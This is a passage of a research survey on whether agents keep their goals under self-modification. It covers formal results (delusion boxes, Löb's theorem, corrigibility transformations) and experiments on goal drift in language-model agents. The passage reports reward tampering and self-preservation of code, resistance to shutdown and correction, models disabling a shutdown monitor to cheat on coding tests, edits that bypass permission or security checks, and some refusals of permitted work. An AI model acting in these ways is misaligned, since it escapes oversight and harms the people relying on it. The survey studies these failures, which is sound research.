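| Ignorant | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | Either | 1.4 or 1.2 |
| Realistic | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 | Keep | 1.4 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of the result in each row. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the constant function is always optimal, because it gives the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). An ignorant agent assigns the same value to every modification, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function.

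The proof for realistic agents works one step at a time. Suppose the next policy would do worse than the current one after some input. The agent assigns every input a positive probability, so adopting that policy has a lower expected value than keeping the current one, and an optimal agent won't adopt it. The same reasoning applies to the next step. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function.

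They describe part of this as nearly tautological, because the realistic value function is defined as expected utility by the original standard. The theorem also shows that ties between optimal choices do no harm. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, a result that also holds for ignorant agents.

A harmless rewrite can still change the utility function. If nothing the realistic mouse might see would make left the better move, it can harmlessly replace "get cheese" with "go right". The theorem guarantees that the mouse will get as much cheese as before, but it may no longer want cheese. The causal tests of Kenton and colleagues would reveal the difference, because the new mouse would keep going right after an experimenter moved the cheese. The guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own choices can produce. If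 the mouse never goes left, its new policy for what to do after going left can be arbitrarily bad.

### Agents that make small mistakes

Real agents don't always find the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens to the theorem if an agent's choice can fall short of the best available value by up to ε. Suppose the agent considers a modification that will lose it δ at step *t*. Discounted to the first step, this loss is γ^(*t*−1) × δ. The agent may accept the modification if the discounted loss is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(*t*−1). An agent that can't modify itself chooses afresh at step *t*, and its choice is again within ε of the best.

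Tětek and colleagues compare this with three agents that always choose the action they judge best but have slightly wrong knowledge. Each agent gets between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step, so the most it can lose is 1/(1 − γ). The examples in the last column come from putting ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 into their formulas, which makes the maximum loss 10.

| Imperfection | Bound on the value lost at step *t* | Example |
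|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε below the best | min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, 1.75 at step 50, 10 from step 67 |
| Utilities wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
| Discount factor γ when the correct one is γ* | About (2γ*^*k* − 1)/(1 − γ*) | 87 out of a possible 100 if γ* = 0.99 |

In the last row, *k* is the number of steps over which the agent's own discounting halves the weight of a reward, about 6.6 here.

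Only the first bound grows with time. An agent with wrong knowledge never accepts a modification that looks harmful by that knowledge, so its errors don't build up, though they can still be very large, as the impatient agent shows. The bounds describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect optimiser will deteriorate this much. The growing loss matters if the designers care about the distant future and included discounting only to make the calculations manageable. It doesn't matter to someone who really cares about discounted utility, because the loss never exceeds ε when discounted back to the start.

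The first bound also applies only to the average loss. Suppose the first input is a particular signal with probability 0.001. An agent could rewrite itself so that it fails permanently after seeing that signal, losing 9 of the 10 available units. The expected loss is only 0.009, so an agent with ε = 0.01 may accept the change.

This analysis and Everitt and colleagues' both assume *modification-independence*, which means that the agent's utility and expected inputs may depend on its actions in the world but not on which modifications it has made. This makes it possible, in the proofs, to replace a later policy with the original and compare the two in otherwise identical circumstances. The assumption excludes Omohundro's agent that adopts a taste for revenge, because its rivals react to the modification itself. It also excludes an agent whose utility depends on its own stored utility function,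 and an agent that acts better because it has freed some memory.

### Rewritten inputs and rewritten code

An agent can also abandon its task while keeping its utility function. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) gives four kinds of agent a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before receiving them.

A reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is the reward it receives, uses the box to set its reward to the maximum. If it expects an average reward of *r* without the box, it will use the box once its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is two-thirds for *r* = 0.5. A goal-seeking agent, which aims to receive certain observations, feeds itself those observations. A prediction-seeking agent feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict. A knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, tries to rule out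 as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It won't keep using the box, because it can't learn about the outside world from inputs it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and write the agent's code. An agent that uses the box now has a reason to protect its code, because a change could stop it from using the box. They argue that, in a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent's best behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also come to resemble this survival agent, but they face a dilemma, because faking their inputs hides threats from them. The knowledge-seeking agent protects its code too, but only as a means to learning more. It is therefore the only one of the four that keeps doing its intended task, though it becomes more timid.

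Ring and Orseau argue most of this informally, but they identify a possibility that the theorem about realistic agents doesn't rule out. Everitt and colleagues note that their realistic chess agent won't replace its utility function but might rewrite the chessboard program to report wins. An observer who had attributed to the agent the goal of winning at chess would then say that its goal had changed, even though its utility function had been the reward all along.

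Omohundro's remedy is to define utility in terms of what should happen in the world rather than in terms of a number stored in the machine. This removes the incentive to fake the number. But the agent's goal must then refer to something in its model of the world, so the agent may face the ontological crises that de Blanc described.

### Trusting a successor by proof

The agents in these theorems can calculate the value of any future policy. An agent that builds a more intelligent successor usually can't, because it would have to work out moves that only the successor is clever enough to find. *Embedded Agency* treats this as a harder version of the *tiling agents problem*, in which an agent tries to ensure it can trust its future selves to help with its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed the problem in a 2013 draft.

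*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that a set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them, so they repeat over time as tiles repeat across a floor. It also restates Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Vingean Principle*, which requires an account of trust to work even if the first agent can't predict what its successor will do. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took up the same problem in *Vingean Reflection*. They thought it important because machines that improve themselves may become far more intelligent than humans, so the first machine's reasoning about its later versions has to be reliable (MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

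Suppose that an agent acts only after proving in a formal system *T* that its action will achieve its goal. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule, and reasons as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if *T* proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

The argument doesn't require predicting particular actions, but the agent can't prove its second step. According to *Löb's theorem*, if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* already proves *P*. The agent can therefore prove "if *T* proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" only if *T* already proves that the action is safe. Checking every action in this way would defeat the purpose of building a more intelligent successor. If *T* proved such a conditional for every statement, it would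 prove every statement, including false ones.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself: "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*".

1. Suppose that *T* proves *S*. It then also proves that it proves *S*, and by combining these two results it proves *P*.
2. *T* can carry out that reasoning itself, so it proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *T* proves *P*".
3. We assumed that *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*". Combining this with the previous step gives "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*", which is *S* itself.
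4. *T* has now proved *S*. It can also prove that it has done so, and *P* follows.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies the three conditions this argument needs. *T* must prove that each of its theorems is provable in *T*, prove that it can always do this, and prove that ordinary inferences from its theorems are also theorems. Standard logics of knowledge and belief meet these conditions and also assume that what an agent knows is true, or that what it believes is consistent. They become inconsistent once they allow sentences like *S*. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy are based on such logics.

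The difficulty also arises when an agent rewrites its own code instead of building a separate successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such an agent can't even affirm that its reasoning before the change was sound.

### What the partial solutions cost

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. If *T*₁ consists of *T*₀ plus the statement that *T*₀ is sound, an agent using *T*₁ can trust a successor that uses *T*₀. But each generation has to give up some reasoning power. An agent that starts ten levels above *T*₀ can build a chain of ten successors, and the last can't trust a successor that uses the same system it does.

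"Paradoxes of rational agency" discusses two constructions that avoid this decline. Each produces an endless series of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. The paper also considers letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first agent only has to decide whether to accept its conclusions. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The machine would then keep its goal partly because some of its code could not change.

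Another option is to change the logic. "Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents" offers two logics that avoid the obstacle while keeping a plausible account of knowledge and belief. Any such logic has to drop either one of the assumptions behind Löb's theorem or the principle that whatever the agent knows is true. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, instead gives up certainty and proposes estimating and minimizing the probability that a system will fail.

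Demski and colleagues build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents use *updateless decision theory*, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses its entire policy at once. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the world is fair, meaning that only outward behaviour affects utility, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is short, but it doesn't involve trusting a successor, because the agent has already chosen every later action.

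In a more realistic version, the agent chooses one action at a time and is uncertain about its other choices, so it may want to modify itself. Suppose somebody offers it a red and a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it this is the second round and offers the buttons again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability *q* to pressing red in the other round, red is worth 5*q* and green is worth 10(1 − *q*). Red looks better whenever *q* is above two-thirds, although pressing green both times would be best. An agent like this could gain by rewriting itself to choose whole policies.

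Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption and then prove that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. They also assume that each modification changes the response to only one observation and can't trigger further modifications, and that the agent can value its future best action as highly as if it knew which action that would be. They compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it nearly violates the Vingean Principle. Their results, presented as sketches, show that removing the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem still leaves the question of how an agent with limited computing power can estimate the quality of choices it hasn't yet made.

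### Approving one update at a time

A less ambitious approach is to test each proposed update and apply only those that pass. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the agents can be arbitrary programs, no test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject every other update.

In the simplest case Moser and colleagues consider, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0. The proposed replacement runs the test for improvement on itself, then outputs 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it. The test is wrong either way, because it accepts a replacement that scores no better or rejects one that does. They extend the result to randomized tests that are wrong at most a third of the time, and to searches that only have to find one improvement among the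 proposals.

Safe updating is still possible. A test that rejects everything never accepts a bad update, and a cautious test could still accept many good ones. The guarantees also hold if the test examines a limited number of proposals and runs each for a limited time, but they then apply only to the score within that time. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the score within the time limit rises at every step while the true score falls. For example, each update might gain a mouse one piece of cheese in the first hundred moves but lose it two pieces afterwards. After ten updates, a test limited to those hundred moves would record a gain of ten pieces, although the mouse would be ten pieces worse off overall.

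### Goals that accept updates

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent with the wrong utility function resists correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* tries to remove this resistance. The paper treats the agent's goal as part of the state, so it can define what accepting a correction involves. A goal is *corrigible* if the agent's best actions would not change if the goal were guaranteed to survive every update sent through approved channels. An agent with such a goal therefore gains nothing by blocking updates.

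The paper's example is a robot that has to reach a target by crossing a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. A button elsewhere prevents such requests. The transformation works in three steps:

1. Let the robot refuse a request at no cost, so that it has no reason to go out of its way to prevent one.
2. Reward each action with the value it would have had under the original goal if the robot had refused all requests, whether or not it really does refuse.
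3. Add a small bonus δ for accepting requests.

The robot receives the reward as soon as it chooses an action and doesn't plan for later rewards, so it gains nothing by preserving its goal. Suppose the direct route is worth 8 if nothing stops the robot, a shutdown request arrives half the time and makes the trip worth nothing, and pressing the button first reduces the value to 6. Let δ be 0.1.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
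|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
| Direct route, accept requests | 4 | 8.1 |
| Button first, refuse requests | 6 | 6 |
| Button first, accept requests | 6 | 6.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot refuses requests. If its designers forbid refusals, it presses the button, because 6 is more than 4. Under the transformed goal, it takes the direct route and accepts requests.

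The paper proves that this works for any goal that doesn't itself assign value to which goal the agent has. The transformed goal doesn't reduce performance before the first request, provided that an action's results don't depend on which goal the agent has. In an experiment, three language models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% of the time when a prompt described the transformed goal.

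A corrigible agent could build a successor that isn't corrigible. The paper therefore adds a penalty for doing so, but it assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents and leaves a full definition of those actions to later work. This difficulty is common when the state space is enlarged.

### Edits that change what an agent can learn

An edit can also preserve an agent's utility function but damage its ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the *utility-learning tension* in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. Their agents modify themselves whenever they can prove that an edit immediately raises their utility on the evidence they have, but such an edit may leave them less able to generalize from that evidence to new cases.

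In one example, an agent sorts points on a line into two classes by whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each point. It can edit itself to use higher-degree polynomials, and each increase in degree may improve the fit to its data. A polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels on 20 different points, even labels chosen at random. If the agent reaches that degree with only 20 examples, a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify the next point correctly.

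Wang and colleagues call a family of rules learnable if some fixed amount of data is enough to get close to the best rule in the family, whatever the source of the data. They prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if all the families it could reach under its own criterion for accepting edits, taken together, have bounded capacity. Capacity is roughly how many examples a family can label in every possible way. They suggest accepting an edit only if it improves performance on separate data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data.

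Edits can also narrow what an agent can learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* describes an agent that learns from task rewards and human corrections, and repeatedly edits itself to give the corrections less weight. If each edit halved that weight, a correction would have less than a thousandth of its original effect after ten edits, while performance on the task might look just as good. An agent might also discard concepts that don't help it earn rewards, such as consent. It would then be unable to learn the general point of a correction that depends on them. The paper calls an agent *teachable* if it can still take in corrections after any edit it is allowed to make.

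Some goals depend on learning, such as the goal of doing what a user would approve of. An agent with this goal could edit itself in a way that leaves the goal word for word the same but removes its ability to find out what the user approves of. Omohundro's argument gives the agent a reason to avoid such an edit, but only if it can foresee the damage.

### What the proofs keep fixed

Wang and colleagues let the agent's set of hypotheses grow but keep the examples, possible labels and measure of error fixed. The other proofs about keeping a goal also define success over something self-modification can't change. Everitt and colleagues, like Tětek and colleagues, use the set of histories of moves and inputs, with the record of modifications removed. Demski and colleagues keep the sets of observations and actions fixed, and Perrier's test for what persists applies within a single state space.

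Suppose the two-step mouse has a straw, a case that Everitt and colleagues don't consider. After walking right on its first move, it could adopt a policy of using the straw to drag the cheese towards itself, which works with probability 0.9. Its utility function covers only left and right moves, so the theorem doesn't apply until somebody assigns a utility to getting the cheese by dragging it.

If dragged cheese is worth 1, the new policy is worth 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6, compared with 1.4 for the old one, and a realistic mouse adopts it. If only cheese the mouse walks to counts, the new policy is worth 0.7 + 0 = 0.7, and the mouse refuses it. The theorem covers both mice and guarantees that each will go on acting well by its own utility function. It can't show which of them has the goal the observer attributed to the mouse before there were any straws.

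Omohundro came close to this problem when he argued that a system would want to make its goals very clear before modifying itself. A designer may have left a goal implicit in an algorithm, and later versions of the system can serve that goal only if they know what it is. But clarifying a goal that never covered dragged cheese means adding to it, and the current utility function gives the agent no basis for choosing what to add.

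## Experiments on language-model agents: long tasks, inherited contexts and self-editing

The theorems about self-modification concern agents with a known utility function, which language models don't have. Instead, a developer usually states a goal in the model's prompt. The model's behavior then depends on its *weights*, the numbers fixed by training, and its *context*, the text it is working from, which includes the prompt and a record of its earlier steps. The weights stay the same while the agent works, but the context grows, so the agent's behavior can change without retraining. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes feedback from agents' shared memory as "implicit self-modification" of the context they work in.

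*Goal drift* is a measured departure over time from the goal an agent was given. To measure it, an experimenter has to choose a goal to give the agent, a task where the agent's actions show which goal they serve, and a standard for what counts as keeping to it.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had models manage investments for a fictional firm. They prompted each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each quarter, the model received new prices and money, and used tools to buy and sell shares. Each stock suited one of the two goals, so every purchase counted towards one or the other.

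In one setting, the agent also received 30 quarters of news and emails that favoured the other goal, such as complaints from pension funds about poor returns. None of these messages contained an instruction to change its goal. In another, the agent's prompt was to make money until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions. The money-making phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third setting combined the switch with the messages. The weights, tools and prompt stayed the same within a run, so the experiment tested the effect of a growing context.

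Arike and colleagues scored drift through action by subtracting the share of available money that the agent put into the right stocks from the share in a baseline run without pressure or a temporary goal. If the agent put 80% of the money into the right stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its score was 0.2. A second score, for drift through inaction, measured how much of the final portfolio was still in stocks bought for the temporary goal, again compared with the baseline.

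A model that ignored its goal in both runs would show no drift on these scores. Negative differences also count as zero before averaging, so random variation raises the average. If half the pairs of runs differ by +0.1 and half by −0.1, the average score is 0.05, although the mean difference is zero.

The experiment used four models from 2024, with 20 runs in each condition. When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93 under pressure, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. In the profit condition, the more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. A stronger prompt telling the agent that the stated goal was its only goal nearly eliminated drift. Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents drifted more towards low emissions because they already preferred low emissions or because the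 messages promoting that goal were more persuasive.

The switch from a temporary goal was harder for most models, even with the stronger prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift through action in 240 runs, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right new stocks but increasingly failed to sell the old ones. At the end, the experimenters asked the agents what their goal was, and the answers matched the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did in most runs.

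Arike and colleagues then tried to find the cause of the drift. They replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the prompt wasn't the main problem. They next replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, and drift scores rose with the number of strings, which suggests that agents copy patterns in their own record. This evidence is weakened by the scoring, because an agent that copies random strings can't use its tools and so gets the maximum score without adopting the competing goal. Most of the correlations with the original drift scores were also not statistically significant.

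### Continuing another agent's record

If agents copy their record, a model that holds its goal well might still lose it when it takes over from one that doesn't. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the same simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last two were run with and without extended reasoning before each reply. All of these newer models showed almost no drift under 30 quarters of pressure to abandon profit.

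The experimenters then gave each model the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it continue for ten more quarters. The prompt and the model's weights were unchanged; only the history in the context differed. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude seemed to identify the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently made a full return. When the record included a temporary goal lasting 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten quarters. The others mostly invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

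In the first test, all the models continued the same run, so some of the effect may be specific to that record. The result still matters to anyone who replaces a model partway through a job, because the new model inherits its predecessor's record as well as a prompt.

Menon and colleagues also changed the drift score. If *S* is the money in the right stocks, *M* the money in the wrong stocks and *B* the total budget, the new score is

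½ − ½ × (*S* − *M*) / *B*.

This measure describes the agent's current position, whereas the action score of Arike and colleagues adds up its purchases over time. Suppose an agent receives one unit of money per quarter. It buys the wrong stocks for five quarters, then sells them and buys only the right ones for the next five. Counting the 5 units from sales, it has spent 10 of its 15 available units on the right stocks. Its action score is therefore 1/3 compared with a perfect baseline, because the score still counts the early purchases of the wrong stocks, but its final position scores 0 because it now holds only the right ones.

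Some apparent drift came from an incomplete instruction. When the prompt didn't mention money already invested, GPT-5-mini failed to recover fully from GPT-4o mini's record. It recovered consistently when told to use its whole budget, including existing stocks. The experimenters had counted keeping old stocks as drift, but the original prompt didn't clearly specify what to do with them.

In a second simulation, models ordered patients in an emergency room. The prompt told them to put insured patients first, while deaths and messages from administrators pushed them to prioritise the sickest. The drift score was the share of possible ordering mistakes that the model made. If two insured and two uninsured patients alternate in the queue, starting with an insured patient, one uninsured patient is ahead of one insured patient. That is one of four possible mistakes, so the score is 0.25. When models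 took over GPT-4o mini's record of a run under pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable remaining drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than trading stocks. A model's resistance to drift in one task therefore poorly predicts its resistance in another.

### Rival explanations of the same behaviour

Two further tests set the prompt against other influences. In the first, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and the experimenters then rewrote the original prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. In the second, the prompt gave profit as the goal and a user message immediately after it gave low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the prompt in every run, while Gemini usually followed the user message.

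An observer can use these results to compare the instructed goal with other goals they could attribute to each model, although Menon and colleagues don't make this comparison. The table shows what each model mostly followed.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure alone | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| Takeover of a drifting record | Prompt | Record | Record |
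| Prompt rewritten midway | New prompt | Record | New prompt |
| User contradicts prompt | Prompt | Usually prompt | User |

The rule "pursue the goal in the prompt" predicts GPT-5.1's behaviour in all four tests. The rule "carry on as the record shows, or follow the prompt if there is no record" predicts Qwen3-235B's behaviour better. Neither rule fits Gemini. The pressure test alone couldn't distinguish between the rules, because both predict the same behaviour from a model that has followed its prompt so far.

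In the emergency-room task, a model that moves a dying uninsured patient to the front has drifted from its instructions, but it may be acting consistently on a preference that came from training. Menon and colleagues mention such preferences as a possible influence on their results but don't test for them.

### Agents that write their own prompts

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Each run started with an empty prompt. In each round, the model drafted a new prompt and tried it in conversations with a copy of itself. It then adopted the draft, rejected it or declared that it was finished. The weights and tools stayed fixed.

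Six models each ran three times under each of three instructions, for a total of 54 runs. One instruction set no goal, another was for the model to make itself happier, and the third was for it to make itself better. Both Claude models stopped in every run, after three rounds on average. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs, and Stroganov let one of the other eight continue to 101 rounds.

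Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in at least five of every model's nine runs, and no model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value. The wording was less stable. In 22 of the 54 runs, the prompt at some point lost every word it had used for at least one of four concepts: honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty.

Models sometimes kept a behaviour after deleting the words for it from their prompts. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The new prompt no longer mentioned helpfulness or uncertainty, but in more than 15 test situations the model found no loss of capability compared with its previous, 50-word prompt. GPT-4o, by contrast, kept its value words in its longest run while continually rewriting the text around them. At round 50 it reported a significant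 improvement after mostly swapping adjectives and headings, such as "Adaptive" for "Dynamic".

To check whether such changes improved the answers, Stroganov generated one answer with the old prompt and one with the new. A judge then compared them without knowing which was which. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times.

| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No stable verdict |
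|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the Claude models' wins came from their first prompt. Of the six comparisons of their later changes, two came out better, two came out worse and two had no stable verdict.

The model that wrote the prompts also judged the answers, working under the old prompt. Stroganov takes the last row to mean that GPT-4o's answers weren't changing, but a judge that always picked the first answer would produce the same row however different the answers were. An independent judge could separate these explanations. The judge also compared only quality, so two equally good answers might still reflect different values.

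Value words may persist simply because the same weights wrote every prompt. Honesty could then keep reappearing even if no version passed it on to the next. In the five models that Stroganov could test, each model's final prompts were closer to the values it stated when simply asked than to those stated by any other model, which supports this explanation. An experimenter could test for inheritance by putting an unusual value, such as a love of rhyme, in the first prompt and seeing how long it lasted.

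These runs also qualify Goertzel's view that a language model has no particular tendency to restore a goal deleted from its prompt, because the models wrote honesty into an empty prompt without being told to. But training probably encouraged honesty, and the runs provide no evidence that a model would restore an arbitrary instruction to cut emissions.

### Fixed values and revised values

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) first kept the words fixed and let the agent's programs change. Claude Opus 5 repeatedly improved a program for tasks such as packing circles into a square. Each run had 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes, and the agent carried only its saved code and notes between sessions. The weights, task and scoring stayed fixed.

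The experimenters restored a short statement of values at the start of every session. Four of the statements were based on values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including openness to change and its opposite, conservation. One control statement said that the agent had no values, and another contained irrelevant text of similar length. The experimenters ran the agent ten times with each statement on each of six tasks.

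Liang and colleagues measured performance on data the agent hadn't seen and reported *Cliff's delta*, the probability that a run from one group beats a run from another minus the probability that it loses. Across all tasks, openness scored +0.38 and conservation −0.27 against no values, and openness scored +0.58 against conservation. On a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, every openness run beat every conservation run. The final conservation programs all built the polygon from columns, while the final openness programs all used more flexible searches.

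The same statements influenced scores more when the agent could change more of its program. In the game 2048, average scores under the six statements spanned 1.81 standard deviations when the agent could rewrite the whole program, but only 0.70 when it could just adjust the settings of a fixed engine. An observer who saw an agent gain the ability to rewrite its engine might therefore mistake the stronger influence of an old value for a new value. The effect also depended on the model's weights. With Claude Haiku, a cheaper model, openness and conservation gave similar scores on the polygon problem.

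Liang and colleagues then let agents revise their own values while working on the polygon problem. The average score for openness fell from 571,927 to 557,242 and the average for conservation rose from 511,544 to 536,851, so the gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 60,383 points to 20,391. The revised statements grew to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the task.

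Similar scores don't show that the agents' values had become similar, since different programs can perform equally well. The openness group did worse, so the agents didn't simply learn to revise their values in ways that raised their scores. Liang and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee the design of values. They didn't test the revised statements on other tasks, where the difference might matter more. A general preference for bold changes can guide work on any program, but advice about drawing polygons is little help in packing circles.

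### When an old test stops measuring the goal

A program can behave exactly as before and still stop serving its purpose. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that must have permission before they act. Language models with fixed weights repeatedly edited these programs, often to make them cheaper to run. The experimenters later changed how permissions worked.

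The original program checks permission before every protected action. A second version saves computation by caching the result until the version number on an access token changes, and it passes all the initial tests. The service then introduces delegated permission, which someone can withdraw without changing that number. When this happens, the original program stops but the caching version continues. Until then, "act only with permission" and "act while the version number is unchanged" described the behaviour equally well.

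In 72 runs, the experimenters changed the rules in this way after four rounds of editing. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 then acted without permission. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse some permitted work, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. The original programs also remained correct, so the new rules had exposed a problem with the edits.

In a second experiment, a system stored earlier programs with their test scores and used those scores to choose among them. After the permission rules changed, the old scores led it to keep choosing the same unsafe program in 22 of 48 runs, although a correct one was available in every case. When the experimenters updated the scores and let the search continue, all 48 selected programs were correct on the main tests. Three were still unsafe on new combinations of events, so current tests can also miss part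 of the goal.

An unsafe program can stay in use even after its failure is detected, if every proposed replacement also fails and the system's rule is to keep the current program. Zhang and colleagues started with 42 failed programs and compared repairs that edited the failed program with repairs that edited the original. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe with the first method and one with the second. Inherited code can therefore carry a mistake forward, as an inherited record does.

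*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case reported by Roesner and Kohno. Corrupted practice tasks led a self-improving system to add an instruction to skip a security check on websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further self-improvement on clean tasks.

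Agents can also acquire bad habits when their tasks are not corrupted. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes agents that follow rules at first, then shift towards self-interest as they accumulate memories of cases where breaking the rules benefited them. *SEABench* (2026) compares agents before and after a series of updates to test whether ordinary adaptation can lead to unsafe behaviour later.

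### Measuring words, answers and actions

A drift score could instead compare an agent's answers directly, without deciding which actions serve the goal. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index that measures how far a model's current answer has moved from its first one:

0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × layout + 0.29 × distribution.

The first part measures the distance between numerical representations of the answers' meanings. The last part compares the spread of recent answers with the original spread. Sahoo and colleagues derived the weights from examples that people had labelled as drifting or not, and set the alarm threshold at 0.44.

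They tested the index with the model Qwen3-8B on 189 coding, mathematics and factual questions. In each cycle, they put feedback on the previous answer into a prompt asking for a better one. They call the result an improved model, but the procedure they describe changes the prompt without retraining the model. The average quality score for code rose from 0.672 to 0.795, with an average index of 0.320. They report in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged within the 20-cycle limit and in another that 91.5% did, so it is unclear how many converged.

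Distance from the first answer is a poor measure of distance from a goal. Suppose a model first gives a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, then a correct one with a full explanation. If the four parts of the index were 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the index would be 0.49, high enough to trigger the alarm even though the second answer was closer to what the user wanted. Changing one digit in a correct answer could make it wrong but barely affect the index. On the factual questions, separate checks found 91 fabrications, although the average index was 0.354, well below the alarm level.

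The experiments therefore measure different kinds of persistence.

| Study | What changes | What stays fixed | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues | The record in the context | Weights, prompt, tools | Money put into or left in the wrong stocks |
| Menon and colleagues | The record, sometimes the prompt | Weights, tools | Current investments or order of patients |
| Stroganov | The system prompt | Weights, tools | Value words and judged quality |
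| Liang and colleagues | Code, and sometimes values | Weights, task, scoring | Performance on unseen data and features of the code |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Answers and improvement prompts | Questions, apparently weights | Distance from the first answer |
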